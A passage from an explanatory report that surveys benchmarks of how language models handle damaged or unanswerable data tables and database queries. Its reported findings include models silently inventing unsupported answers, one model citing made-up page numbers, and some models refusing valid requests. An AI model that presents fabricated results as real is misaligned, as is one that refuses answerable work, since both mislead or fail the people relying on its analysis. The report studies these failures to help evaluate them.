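The spacing of the critical rows also mattered. In 59 tables, the researchers either bunched these rows together or spread them out, while keeping their average position fixed. Without code, spreading them out lowered complete discovery by 16.2 points for Qwen Plus, 9.6 for MiniMax and 7.9 for GPT-5 Mini. With code, the drops were 2 to 4 points and could again be due to chance.

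Qwen Plus usually missed only a few of the scattered rows. Its rate of finding every critical row without code fell from 72.3% to 56.1%, but the average share it found fell only from 81.8% to 77.0%.

A smaller experiment on 41 tables from WikiSQL, a collection of Wikipedia tables, gave a similar result for spacing. The researchers blanked three relevant cells in each table. Qwen-Turbo found all three blanks in 80.5% of attempts when they were close together and 48.0% when they were far apart. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the rates were 64.2% and 35.0%. The effect of position was less consistent.

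Testers may underestimate a model that works without code if they always damage the first few rows, and overestimate it if they damage neighbouring rows. They should vary the positions of the damaged rows and record them in the log of changes.

### Marked and repaired tables

In the second experiment, the three models answered questions about three versions of each of the 154 reviewed tables. The first version was the damaged table, unchanged. The second had an "ERROR" label around each critical value and a notice that these values were definitely wrong. The notice instructed the model to correct a marked value if the table supported a reliable replacement, and otherwise to exclude the row. The third version contained the reviewers' corrections and omitted the rows they had removed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

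| Model | Method | Damaged | Errors marked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | Direct | 16.2 | 18.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen Plus | Code | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Direct | 35.7 | 31.8 | 67.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Code | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Direct | 18.8 | 22.7 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Code | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |

With code, marking the errors raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, but these gains are uncertain because the confidence intervals include or touch zero. Repairing the errors raised accuracy by a further 39.0 to 59.1 points. The models could nearly always do the calculation once the table was correct, so most of their failures on the marked tables came from mishandling errors that were already marked.

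The results without code are harder to interpret. Qwen Plus got only 29.2% of the repaired tables right, so arithmetic mistakes would have made many of its answers wrong even if it had handled every error correctly.

The marks may also have made the task slightly harder, because a program has to strip the error label from a weight before it can use the weight as a number. The repaired table didn't need this step.

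### Different repairs and wrong repairs

Part of the gap between marked and repaired tables could come from disagreement about the right repair. The reviewers checked their repairs against RADAR's reference answers, so a repaired table leads to the answer scored as correct. A model given the marked table has to choose the repairs itself, and its answer is scored as wrong if it makes a different but defensible choice.

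In RADAR's film-couples question, one of the reviewed tasks, dropping the five rows with impossible age differences is defensible but counts as wrong. The notice on the marked tables favoured correction, but when the models used code, they also received RADAR's standard instruction to discard suspect rows.

In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen Plus a list of suspect rows with either brief guidance or detailed rules on when to correct a value, remove a row or leave it alone. For 111 of the 141 tables with critical rows, the list included every critical row. The model got 54 of these 111 tables wrong with the brief guidance and 39 wrong with the detailed rules.

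Clearer rules prevented some failures, as the objection implies, but the model still failed on more than a third of these tables. The rules also included advice on parsing numbers and checking code, so not all of the improvement came from defining what counts as a correct repair.

Formatting errors are a useful check because they leave little room for disagreement about the right fix. For example, "22 lbs" should be read as 22 pounds, not dropped. Even with the detailed rules, Qwen Plus got 15 of the 53 tables with formatting errors wrong.

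Disagreement over repairs therefore probably explains some, but not most, of the 39.0 to 59.1 points. The exact share is unknown because the researchers accepted only RADAR's answer. A more direct test would calculate the answer from each defensible repair and accept any of those answers.

### Inspecting shuffled copies

If a model misses errors because of where they are, showing it the rows in several orders should help. Zhang and colleagues built this into a workflow called Geometry-Balanced Discovery and Intervention (GBDI):

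1. Software makes five copies of the table, each with the rows in a random order.
2. The model inspects each copy in a separate session and lists the suspect rows.
3. Software merges the lists and keeps every row that at least one session reported.
4. The model receives the original table, the merged list, the detailed rules and access to Python. It checks each suspect row, then corrects it, removes it or leaves it alone in a working copy.
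5. The model answers the question from the working copy.

The researchers tested the workflow on all 313 cases in RADAR's smaller set. They added two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air (from the Chinese company Z.ai).

| Model | Code alone (%) | Workflow (%) | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 54.0 | 64.9 | 10.9 (5.3 to 16.5) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 41.2 | 49.5 | 8.3 (2.9 to 14.0) |
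| MiniMax-M2.5 | 32.6 | 51.1 | 18.5 (11.9 to 25.6) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 56.9 | 60.7 | 3.8 (-2.5 to 9.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 59.7 | 67.7 | 8.0 (2.9 to 12.5) |

MiniMax's gain of 18.5 points overstates the workflow's benefit. The model's best score with an ordinary method was 44.4%, without code, and the workflow beat that by only 6.7 points.

The method adds five readings of the whole table and one response for the repairs, so a question can take up to 11 responses instead of 5. That may be acceptable for a monthly report but not for a service that answers thousands of questions an hour.

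Shuffling clearly helped Qwen Plus find errors. The complete discovery rate was 58.9% with five readings of the table in its original order and 78.7% with five shuffled readings. The effect on final answers was less certain. Shuffling corrected 39 answers and spoiled 26, which raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.9%, but the interval for the gain includes zero. The detailed rules raised accuracy by 6.4 points over brief guidance with the same list of suspects, and the interval for that gain excludes zero.

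More readings also produced more false alarms. The merged list averaged 10.0 rows, compared with 6.9 for a single reading, and it contained at least one row for 10 of the 13 tables with no critical rows. The false alarms did limited harm because the model checked the listed rows before it changed anything. On undamaged tables, Qwen Plus still got 49 of 53 answers right. But a hospital that sent the merged list straight to its records staff would give them many correct rows to investigate.

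The study did not include the strongest models of 2026, so how much they would gain from the workflow is unknown.

### Detecting planted anomalies

*TABARD* (2025), by Roy Choudhury, Kaniyar Narayana Iyengar and colleagues, tests whether models can name the damaged cells in a table, rather than answer questions about the data. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to plant errors in tables from four public datasets, producing a benchmark of 5,295 tables. The eight error types include impossible values, contradictions between columns, wrong totals and false facts.

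The team tried prompts that ranged from vaguely mentioning possible "problems" to naming the exact type of error and giving an example. They also tried giving the model the column names and up to 20 values per column, then having it write rules that a program applied to every row. The table gives results for one of the datasets, FeTaQA, which has mostly short tables. Recall is the share of planted errors that the model found.

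| Method | GPT-4o precision (%) | GPT-4o recall (%) | Gemini 1.5 Pro precision (%) | Gemini 1.5 Pro recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague prompt | 38.5 | 55.7 | 29.2 | 56.9 |
| Error type and example | 43.2 | 55.1 | 40.6 | 55.3 |
| Written rules | 18.1 | 63.6 | 39.3 | 71.3 |

With either prompt, both models found just over half the planted errors, and most of the cells they reported did not contain planted errors. Naming the error type reduced false alarms but did not help the models find more errors. Rules written by the models found more, though GPT-4o's rules flagged far too many cells. Roy Choudhury and colleagues suggest that a model shown only a few values writes overly strict rules, which reject rare but valid entries.

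Given written rules, both models found about 95% of the impossible values in these tables. GPT-4o did worst on errors in dates and sequences, finding only 33.0% of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro found 94.6% of those errors but did worst on false facts, finding only 36.9%. The team describes both of these error types as consistently difficult across the whole benchmark.

The benchmark counts only the cells that GPT-4o changed as errors, which makes its scoring harsh when two cells contradict each other. If GPT-4o moved an order date to after the shipping date, a model that named the shipping date instead would get a miss and a false alarm, although the row alone may not show which date is wrong. A model also gets a false alarm for reporting an error that was already in the public tables.

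Two people checked a random 15% of the altered tables and almost always agreed that the planted errors were real, but they could read GPT-4o's explanation of each change, which may have made them more likely to agree. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, although it had helped create the test. Both models in the table are now old. The benchmark doesn't cover missing values because the team excluded tables with empty cells.

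### Error rate, table size and number of distinct values

In *Can LLMs Serve as a Data Error Detection Engine?*, Plazotta and Klettke (2026) tested four open models and six commercial ones, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on 48 artificial datasets. They systematically varied the amount of data and the number of errors.

Of these, 36 were plain lists of colours, car brands or capital cities, with unrelated words such as "tree" mixed in. The other 12 contained customer records with contradictions, such as a city in the wrong country or an age that didn't match the date of birth. The study's "accuracy" is the share of planted errors that a model found. The study gives no false-alarm rate, although some models reported words that were not in the data.

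The models found 99.96% of the errors in lists of 100 entries, 93.16% in lists of 1,000 and 75.00% in lists of 10,000. The last figure is too high because it excludes runs that ended in an error or ran out of time, as 33 of the 90 did according to the study's full results. Counting those runs as finding nothing would lower the average to about 47%.

The number of distinct values also seemed to matter. Across the completed runs, the models found 94.43% of the errors among 5 colours, 93.44% among 50 car brands and 85.22% among 100 capital cities. But the study used only one subject for each number of values, so it can't show whether the models had trouble with the number of cities or with the cities themselves.

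On the customer records, the six commercial models found every error when 0.1% of the entries were wrong. Across the published results, they found an average of about 82% of the errors at an error rate of 1% and 76% at 10%. Some of this decline may come from the length of the list the model had to write. The largest table with results had 20,000 entries, so a 10% error rate meant 2,000 errors to report. Small differences between models mean little, because a table of 1,000 entries with a 1% error rate contains only ten errors, and each one changes the score by ten percentage points.

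Between 70% and 90% of the errors that models missed in the customer records involved a street that was not in the stated city. A model can't detect this kind of error from the record alone and has to know which streets are in the city, so these misses are weak evidence about how well a model checks fields against each other.

### Contact data at Austrian Post

Glock, Dominka-Kiss and colleagues worked with Austrian Post to test models on the kind of records a postal company uses every day (*Detecting and Cleaning Errors in Personal Contact Information with Large Language Models*, 2025). They combined real Austrian addresses with fictional people to make records with 14 fields, and planted eight types of error. They gave every model one record at a time and asked it to find the errors, suggest corrections and explain them.

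Results varied widely between data fields. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, had an F1 score of 0.98 for finding errors in the country field, but no model scored above 0.08 for email addresses or telephone numbers. For first names, the four models found 80% of the errors on average, but only half of the errors they reported were real.

Many false alarms occurred because the models applied rules that did not hold for the data. They flagged the telephone number 77712 as too short, although some older Austrian numbers are that short. They also flagged country codes without a plus sign, but the database did not allow plus signs. When a postal code and city did not match, they tended to report both fields, even though the researchers had changed only one.

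Other false alarms were reasonable. The fictional data sometimes paired a person with an email address in someone else's name, and a model that pointed this out lost marks because the researchers had not planted the mismatch. The scores therefore overstate the false-alarm rate.

Finding an error was usually easier than correcting it. On a second dataset, owned by the company, Llama 3.3 scored 0.99 for finding errors in the country field but 0.36 for correcting them. The models often wrote "AT" or "Austria", but the database accepted only "AUT". The researchers suggest putting the valid code in the prompt, which would make this a fairer test of how a model handles an invalid category.

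The correction score also penalizes caution. When the record lacked the information to restore a value, the models sometimes gave no replacement and told the user to investigate, which earned no marks. Baran, a conventional data-cleaning program, proposes a value for every error it detects, so it can earn marks by guessing correctly. A test for invented facts should reward the models' response, because any replacement would be a guess.

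Unlike Plazotta and Klettke, Glock and colleagues found that the error rate made little difference, from 2.5% to 40%. The two results are compatible because each prompt at Austrian Post contained a single record, so a higher error rate did not give the model a longer table to search or thousands of errors to list. A pipeline that checks records one at a time might avoid some of the decline that Plazotta and Klettke observed, but it could not find contradictions between records.

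### Planted errors in a scoping review

In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to check a table from a scoping review against ten source documents. A scoping review is a broad survey of the research on a subject. The reviewers copy details from each source into a table with one record per source.

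The researchers first gave the model the table that a human reviewer had completed. The model called the entries accurate and suggested some changes, about a fifth of which were useful. The researchers then planted errors by changing publication dates, listing the wrong policy objectives, swapping rows and columns, and inserting random sentences. They repeated the check with a prompt that stressed careful comparison with the sources.

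The model detected 2 of the 39 planted errors: one of the ten wrong dates and one of the four random sentences. It missed every wrong objective and every swap. For two of the random sentences it missed, it gave page numbers in the source where the text supposedly appeared. It also cited page numbers when it confirmed entries that the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column.

The researchers had made up the connection between the random sentences and those sources, so the page numbers the model gave for them were invented. Inventing a page number does more harm than just failing to notice the error, because a reader who sees one will reasonably assume that the model found the passage and is less likely to look for it.

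Two detections out of 39 is too little evidence for a reliable detection rate. If the errors were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 1% and 17%. But one swap of two columns put many entries in the wrong place, so the errors were not independent and the uncertainty is greater. The test also covered only one model, which is now old, and the person who assessed the responses had made the original table. Stewart-Evans and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to find the best prompt and did not repeat the test to check whether the results were stable.

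A small test can prove that a failure is possible, even with one false page number, but it is much weaker evidence of reliability. If a hospital plants ten independent errors in its own records and the model finds all ten, the model could still miss about a quarter of such errors in general.

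## Experiments in which no correct answer remains

When corrupted data can't be repaired, a model that still gives a concrete answer can't have made a different but defensible repair. Unanswerable questions are therefore the most direct test of whether a model makes up answers when it analyzes data.

The best version of the design starts with an answerable question. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), a test built on linguistic puzzles, makes each solvable puzzle unsolvable by deleting one example, so every unsolvable puzzle has a solvable counterpart. In August 2026, Shi and colleagues applied the same idea to data files in TrustDABench.

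### The evidence path

Shi and colleagues treat an analysis as a path of steps from the question to the answer. To find the average weight on ward C2, for example, a model has to find the ward and weight columns, select the C2 patients, read their weights and calculate the average.

Each step *k* needs two things. *F<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the data for that step is accurate, sufficient and consistent, and 0 if it is not. *R<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the model can carry out the step correctly, and 0 if it can't. With *K* steps, the model can reach the correct answer only if

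*F*<sub>1</sub>*R*<sub>1</sub> × *F*<sub>2</sub>*R*<sub>2</sub> × … × *F<sub>K</sub>R<sub>K</sub>* = 1

If the tester blanks the weights, *F* is 0 for the third step, which makes the whole product zero however well the model does the other steps. Seven of the benchmark's operators break the path in this way, so the model should abstain. The other twelve leave every *F* at 1 and change only how the files present the data, so the model should still give the original answer.

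The scheme allows only sufficient or insufficient evidence, so it does not work well for a ward with 19 recorded weights and one blank.

### How the researchers built the cases

The source questions came from two existing benchmarks. AIDABench-QA has 226 questions, mostly about Excel workbooks, and DABench has 257 about CSV files, which are plain-text tables. Each altered case went through five stages:

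1. Claude Haiku 4.5 read the question, the correct answer and a profile of the files, and selected operators that could apply.
2. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, inspected the files, made the smallest edit that would work and recorded it.
3. A program compared the files before and after the edit, and rejected cases that broke the operator's rules.
4. GPT-5.4 checked whether the question still had an answer.
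5. Human experts, from a panel of ten, voted on each case. A case needed at least 90% of the votes to stay in.

About 86% of the candidates remained after the vote. The final set has 2,340 cases, of which 1,205 are unanswerable and 1,135 still have their original answer.

The main text says that GPT-5.4 worked without the selection and construction information in the fourth stage. But the appendix prompt for unanswerable cases gives it the selection plan, the expected refusal and a summary of the edit. The human experts also saw the full construction record. Neither check of these cases was blind, so some of the "unanswerable" questions may still have an answer. The prompt for answerable cases did withhold the construction plan.

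### Scores by model

Shi and colleagues tested eight models that could run Python and Bash code on the files. An LLM judge then compared each model's final answer with the reason the question was unanswerable.

A full refusal is an abstention that gives the right reason and no concrete result, and it earns 1 point. A partial refusal, which still offers some result, earns half a point. Everything else earns nothing, including empty answers and refusals for the wrong reason. The overall score is the average. On AIDABench-QA, GPT-5.5 gave full refusals in 12.99% of cases and partial refusals in 20.46%, so its score was

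12.99 + 0.5 × 20.46 = 23.22%

| Model | Full refusals, AIDABench-QA (%) | Partial refusals, AIDABench-QA (%) | Score, AIDABench-QA (%) | Score, DABench (%) | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12.99 | 20.46 | 23.22 | 25.19 | 24.21 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 9.61 | 10.14 | 14.68 | 15.16 | 14.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.03 | 9.07 | 15.57 | 11.59 | 13.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.76 | 11.92 | 12.72 | 11.59 | 12.16 |
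| GLM-5.2 | 3.57 | 9.82 | 8.48 | 9.72 | 9.10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9.25 | 4.80 | 11.65 | 3.34 | 7.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.27 | 8.01 | 8.27 | 5.68 | 6.98 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 3.56 | 6.94 | 7.03 | 5.05 | 6.04 |

GPT-5.5 came first on both datasets by a wide margin, but it gave no valid refusal, even a partial one, in about two thirds of cases. Much of its lead on AIDABench-QA came from partial refusals, as it gave only slightly more full refusals than Claude Sonnet 5.

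### Deletions and conflicts

The models handled missing evidence badly and conflicting evidence far worse. The eight models averaged 16.49% on the five operators that delete information and 0.46% on the two that create a conflict.

The paper also gives each operator's share of the failures on AIDABench-QA, where a failure is any response that scored zero. Dividing the implied number of failures by the number of responses gives an approximate failure rate for each operator.

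| Operator | What it does | Cases in both datasets | Failure rate, AIDABench-QA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing file | Removes one of several files | 32 | 65 |
| Missing field | Removes a needed column, or asks about one that never existed | 396 | 72 |
| Missing data | Blanks needed values | 282 | 78 |
| Missing at a later step | Removes evidence needed only late in the analysis | 121 | 79 |
| Missing structural context | Removes the sheet names or headings that show what values refer to | 18 | 95 |
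| Duplicate header | Gives two different columns the same name | 208 | 98 |
| Conflicting evidence | Gives two values for the same fact | 148 | 99 |

Missing structural context counts as a deletion, but its failure rate is close to that of the conflicts. In one case, a workbook held staff records on ten sheets named January to October. The edit merged the sheets into one without adding a month column, so every age and job tenure remained, but nothing linked a row to its month.

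This suggests that the important difference is whether the model still has numbers that look usable. After a conflict, a duplicate header or a loss of context, a calculation runs normally and returns a plausible result. If a file is missing, the calculation is more likely to stop. The evidence for this is limited, because only 16 AIDABench-QA cases involve structural context.

Shi and colleagues also sort the failures by the stage of analysis at which the model should have stopped. Matching the question to the right column accounts for the largest share, 27.1%. Detecting ambiguous headers accounts for 19.6%, checking that values are complete for 18.4%, and checking that they agree for 16.7%. The researchers assigned the stages by operator, so column matching comes first because the benchmark has more missing-field cases than any other kind, even though the models failed a smaller proportion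 of them.

### What the models did instead of stopping

In 74.8% of the failures on AIDABench-QA, the model gave an unsupported answer without mentioning any problem. In the rest, it identified the problem but answered anyway, ran out of attempts, or returned something empty or unusable. Models failed in about 82% of all responses, so silent unsupported answers made up about 61% of all responses. The 61% figure estimates silent invention better than the failure rate, which also includes empty answers.

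In one of the appendix's worked examples, the task was to find the average performance score of contract staff and the proportion of high performers, but the edit had deleted the total-score column. Gemini 3 Pro invented a new total by averaging four other scores, because they seemed to be on the same scale, and reported that 16.16% of staff were high performers. The true proportion was at least 58%, according to the paper's figures for the intact file.

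GPT-5.5 received a different version of the same file, with two columns headed "Total Score". It noticed the duplicate and found that the columns disagreed in 399 rows. The Python library it used had automatically renamed the second column "Total Score.1", and the model took this as a reason to prefer the first. It reported a high-performer rate of 58.48%, although the other column would have given 69.79%. The calculation used only numbers from the file, but nothing in the file supported choosing the first column, and the model did not mention the choice in its answer.

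In a ledger of kitchen range hoods, the edit added a second row for the same model and barcode range, with a quantity of 25 instead of 43. The correct total was therefore either 1,133 or 1,151, depending on which row was accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 counted both rows and reported 1,176, which is wrong in either case.

Qwen3.6 27B had to count the people who appeared on both of two lists, one of which was missing. It detected the missing file and answered "0". The correct count from the original files was 30. An operator who saw only the zero would conclude that the lists had no one in common.

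### Changes that leave the answer intact

The other half of the benchmark checks whether models can still answer when the data changes form. Shi and colleagues group the twelve operators into four levels of expected difficulty.

| Level | Operators | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reorder rows; reorder columns; rename a header with a synonym; add a similar but irrelevant column | 316 |
| 1 | Write values in another form; convert units | 99 |
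| 2 | Reshape a table between wide and long form; split one file into linked tables; rearrange headers into levels; reorganise sheets | 424 |
| 3 | Add several tempting but irrelevant columns; add rows that are not real observations | 296 |

The main measure is the model's failure rate on altered versions of questions it originally answered correctly. Suppose a model originally answers two questions correctly. It then fails two of four altered versions of the first and passes the only altered version of the second. It has failed two of five versions, so its failure rate is 40%.

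A second measure averages the loss within each question, then across questions, which gives (50% + 0%) / 2 = 25%. This keeps a question with many altered versions from dominating the result. The measure also divides by all the original questions, including those the model got wrong, so a weak model can look stable. On AIDABench-QA, Qwen3-30B-A3B failed 34.93% of the altered versions, but its loss on the second measure was 8.05 points.

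| Model | Average failure rate on answerable changes (%) | Average score on unanswerable questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.10 | 13.58 |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.56 | 9.10 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.67 | 14.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.04 | 6.98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13.17 | 12.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.23 | 24.21 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 16.79 | 6.04 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.99 | 7.50 |

GPT-5.5 was the best model at refusing but came sixth at keeping the right answer. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the different skills involved. Refusing correctly requires a model to recognise that the evidence has run out, whereas keeping the right answer requires it to work out which rows count and how the tables fit together. Another possibility is that a cautious model sometimes refuses questions it could answer. The published failure rate combines unnecessary refusals with wrong calculations, so it doesn't show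 whether this happened.

Adding rows that were not real observations lowered the performance of all eight models the most. In a hospital table, such a row might be a total at the bottom or a practice entry labelled "test patient". A model that includes it in the average weight gets the wrong answer, even though the row is labelled. Reorganising sheets was the second most damaging change for seven of the eight models. Reordering rows or columns had little effect on performance.

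Failures were 2.82 times as common at level 3 as at level 0, but slightly less common at level 2 than at level 1. Some failures at every level may be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same table on different runs.

### Whether refusing is the right response

A competent analyst sometimes continues when data is missing. In one published case, the task was to calculate the average transaction amount "for records with transaction data". The edit blanked the amount for one of 21 suppliers. Gemini 3 Pro averaged the other 20 and reported $311,100.

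The model's mistake was to present an average for 20 suppliers as if it covered all 21. The blanked amount was about $30,000, so the average for all 21 was about $297,700. Many analysts would also average the other 20 but add that one supplier had no recorded amount, and the wording of the question seems to allow this. Under the benchmark's rules, that answer would earn at most half a point, whereas RADAR often treats leaving out the row as the correct repair.

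The objection also applies to conflicts. *FlowEdit* (2026), a study of mathematical problems with conflicting conditions, argues that such problems usually have several solutions, one for each consistent set of conditions. By that reasoning, the best answer about the range hoods is "1,151 or 1,133, depending on which row is right". That answer is more informative than a refusal and includes nothing made up, but it would probably count as partial under the benchmark's rules.

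Scores would stay low even under more lenient scoring rules. If partial refusals earned full credit, GPT-5.5 would score about 33% on AIDABench-QA and 30% on DABench. If every blanked-value case were dropped from AIDABench-QA because an analyst could reasonably proceed, the average failure rate would still be about 83%, almost the same as before. No model scored above 1.54% on the two kinds of conflict combined. Even if all of that came from half credit, the best model recognised the conflict in only about 3% of cases.

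A more serious gap is that the paper reports no human check of the judge's labels, although it does report a human review of the test cases. Its appendices also omit the judge's prompt. Partial refusals are hard to distinguish from non-refusals. When given the merged monthly sheets, GPT-5.5 grouped employees by the month they were hired and said so in its answer. The researchers classed this as a failure, but another judge might have accepted it as a stated assumption. Differences of a few points between models are therefore unreliable, but the difference between deletions and conflicts is much too large for a few disputed labels to explain.

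### When the prompt allows a model to give no answer

The models might also have answered because their prompt implied that they had to. The appendices include the prompts used to build the benchmark, but not the one given to the tested models. Shi and colleagues write, without giving numbers, that warning models about possible damage can raise their scores significantly, especially for stronger models, but that reliability stays low.

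Tests provide better evidence when they explicitly allow the model to decline to answer. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, gave six models short descriptions of US taxpayers, asked for the tax due, and instructed the models to return an empty value if the facts did not determine the answer. In 78 cases the researchers had removed a necessary amount, such as the taxpayer's income. In 108 they had added a sentence that contradicted another one, for example by having a couple file their taxes both jointly and separately.

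Four of the models solved about 90% or more of the undamaged cases. When the facts contradicted each other, these four abstained at most 15% of the time. In 63% to 76% of these cases, they gave the answer to the original question, as if the added sentence were not there. Sadowski and Chudziak report that the strongest models did abstain when an amount was missing.

Letting models abstain therefore doesn't remove the gap between missing and conflicting facts. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers removed numbers but introduced conflicts in categories. A model given two conflicting filing statuses can still calculate the tax for each, which it can't do when the income is missing.

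The researchers then asked the same models to check the facts without calculating anything. The four strong models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions, though they had seldom recognised them while solving the problem.

This suggests a simple safeguard, in which the pipeline calls the model a second time to check whether the facts conflict and withholds the answer if the model flags a conflict. With this check, the six models abstained on 70% to 83% of the contradictory cases, and their accuracy on undamaged cases fell by at most 5.1 points. It is unknown whether the check would work as well on large tables. A tax case is a few sentences long, but the spreadsheets behind the unanswerable AIDABench-QA questions average about 1,870 rows.

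### Unanswerable questions in general

The problem also occurs outside tables. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with questions that had unknown answers, false premises or too little detail. Training models to reason at length reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training usually helps. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reuses the benchmark and notes that its datasets, like TrustDABench, also contain answerable questions.

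Models can also abstain less often when they search repeatedly than when they search once. *DeclineCraft* (2026) measures how often models abstain when the answer is in neither their training data nor the documents they can search. GPT-5 mini correctly abstained on 43.0% of such questions without searching, 70.3% after a single search and 52.7% when it could search repeatedly. Repeated searches may lower the rate by turning up more material that is loosely related to the question, from which the model can build an answer.

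### Unanswerable database queries

In many pipelines, the model translates a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and other software runs the query, so the model never reads the records. A query based on a wrong assumption still returns a normal-looking table.

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,800 flawed requests with their valid originals. The flaws include ambiguous wording, contradictory conditions, missing columns and questions that SQL can't express. One request asks for the "person with id 5" in a database that has no table of people. A model might interpret "person" as "actor" without saying so and write a query that runs.

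The researchers tested 16 models with three prompts. The ordinary prompt asked for a query but allowed the model to return none. The second added that the request might contain errors and asked the model to judge whether it was valid. The third stated that the request was flawed, which was false for the original requests. The table gives averages over all the models.

| Prompt | Flaws detected (%) | Valid requests that got a query (%) | Valid requests judged valid (%) |
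|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.9 | 98.8 | Not asked |
| May contain errors | 67.2 | 90.3 | 82.6 |
| Is flawed | 93.1 | 52.3 | 32.1 |

The milder warning doubled the detection rate but had moderate drawbacks. The stronger one mostly led models to agree with the prompt. Qwen3.5-397B detected 96.8% of the flaws when told that every request was flawed, but it also withheld a query for 99.6% of the valid requests. A tester who used only flawed requests would have rated it among the best models.

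The most common failure was again to fill the gap with an assumption. In a sample of 8,000 failures, 72.6% involved an interpretation, value or substitute that nothing in the request or database supported. With the ordinary prompt, the figure was 81.0%.

The flaws ranked very differently than in TrustDABench. With the milder warning, the models detected 97.2% of the contradictions within a request, 58.6% of the cases where the database lacked a necessary table or column, and 24.2% of the ambiguous requests. A contradiction within one sentence is easier to see than one between two rows of a spreadsheet. The prompt probably matters too, because the models had to judge the request before answering it. In the tax experiment, the conflicting information was also close together, but the models missed most of the contradictions until the researchers asked them to check. The results for each type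 of flaw cover only the prompt with the milder warning, so they can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the contradictions being easier to see.

Lin and colleagues checked their scoring more thoroughly than Shi and colleagues. Two LLM judges scored every response, and two people checked 2,160 of them. The judges' agreement with the human annotators on whether a model had detected a flaw was 0.95 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Both judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the models tested. For eight of the nine types of flaw, human reviewers also rejected an average of 64.9% of the cases that had passed an automatic check, compared with about 14% in TrustDABench. The two benchmarks are too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast is another reason to check the TrustDABench cases independently.

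A search in October 2026 found no TrustDABench scores for models released since September. The database benchmark does include Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models.

| Model | Flaws detected, ordinary prompt (%) | Flaws detected, milder warning (%) | Valid requests that got a query, milder warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2 | 67.3 | 96.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.7 | 71.7 | 95.5 |
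| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.2 | 95.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24.7 | 62.5 | 92.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 57.9 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 27.2 | 70.6 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.2 | 89.8 | 45.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result with the ordinary prompt and clearly improved on Opus 4.6, but it still missed just over half of the flaws. With the milder warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older model, detected slightly more flaws than Opus 5.5 and wrote a query for almost every valid request. DeepSeek V3.2 detected the most flaws, but it withheld a query for more than half of the valid requests, which would make it useless in most pipelines.

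## Tests of systems that write text from records

Many pipelines use records to write a discharge summary, a report or a completed form. Several programs process the data before and after the model, and any of them can hide the corruption. A tester who sees only the finished text can't tell whether the model invented a patient's weight or copied one that earlier software had inserted.

### A blank weight and an unknown ward code, stage by stage

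Suppose a pipeline receives the hospital-stay record with the weight blank and a ward code, C9, that is not on the hospital's list.

The parser reads the file and turns each entry into a value that other programs can use. Python's standard CSV reader turns a blank into an empty string, while the pandas library turns it into NaN ("not a number"), a value that marks a gap. Developers sometimes replace NaN with 0 so that later calculations don't fail. By default, pandas also treats the text "NA" as a gap, so a ward whose code was NA would lose its code. C9 normally passes through unchanged because a parser has no list of wards to check it against.

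The validation stage checks values against rules, but NaN can pass some of them. It counts as a decimal number, so it passes a check that the weight is numeric. Less-than and greater-than comparisons with NaN are always false, so a rule that rejects weights below 20 kg or above 300 kg also lets it through, while a rule that accepts only weights from 20 to 300 kg stops it. If the software has the list of wards, it can reject the code C9, pass it on with a warning or replace it with a blank. Replacing it turns an invalid category into a missing value, so the model never receives the code and can't report it.

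A prompt template is fixed text with slots for values. A line such as "Weight: {weight} kg" produces different text depending on how a blank value is represented.

| Value after parsing | Line that the model receives |
|---|---|
| Empty string | Weight: kg |
| NaN | Weight: nan kg |
| None (Python's empty value) | Weight: None kg |
| 0 | Weight: 0 kg |

Only the last line gives a false weight, and a model that writes "Weight 0 kg" has copied it correctly. Some templates drop the whole line, including the label, when the weight is empty. The template should also include the list of valid wards.

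**Model and output format.** The model may report both faults, leave them out or replace them with plausible values. But if the output format requires a number for the weight and one of the six valid codes for the ward, the model cannot report either fault without breaking the format.

The checker, the last program in the pipeline, compares the output with the record. If it uses the parsed record, in which the weight is already 0, it will accept "0 kg". If it checks only whether the ward is on the list, it will accept C2 even if the model invented it. The checker needs the original file to catch either error.

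To find where a fault disappeared, the tester should save the record after every stage, along with the exact prompt and the model's unprocessed output.

### Required output fields

Pipelines often require output in JSON, a text format made of named fields, so that another program can read it. A schema lists the fields, the values each field allows, and which fields the model must fill in.

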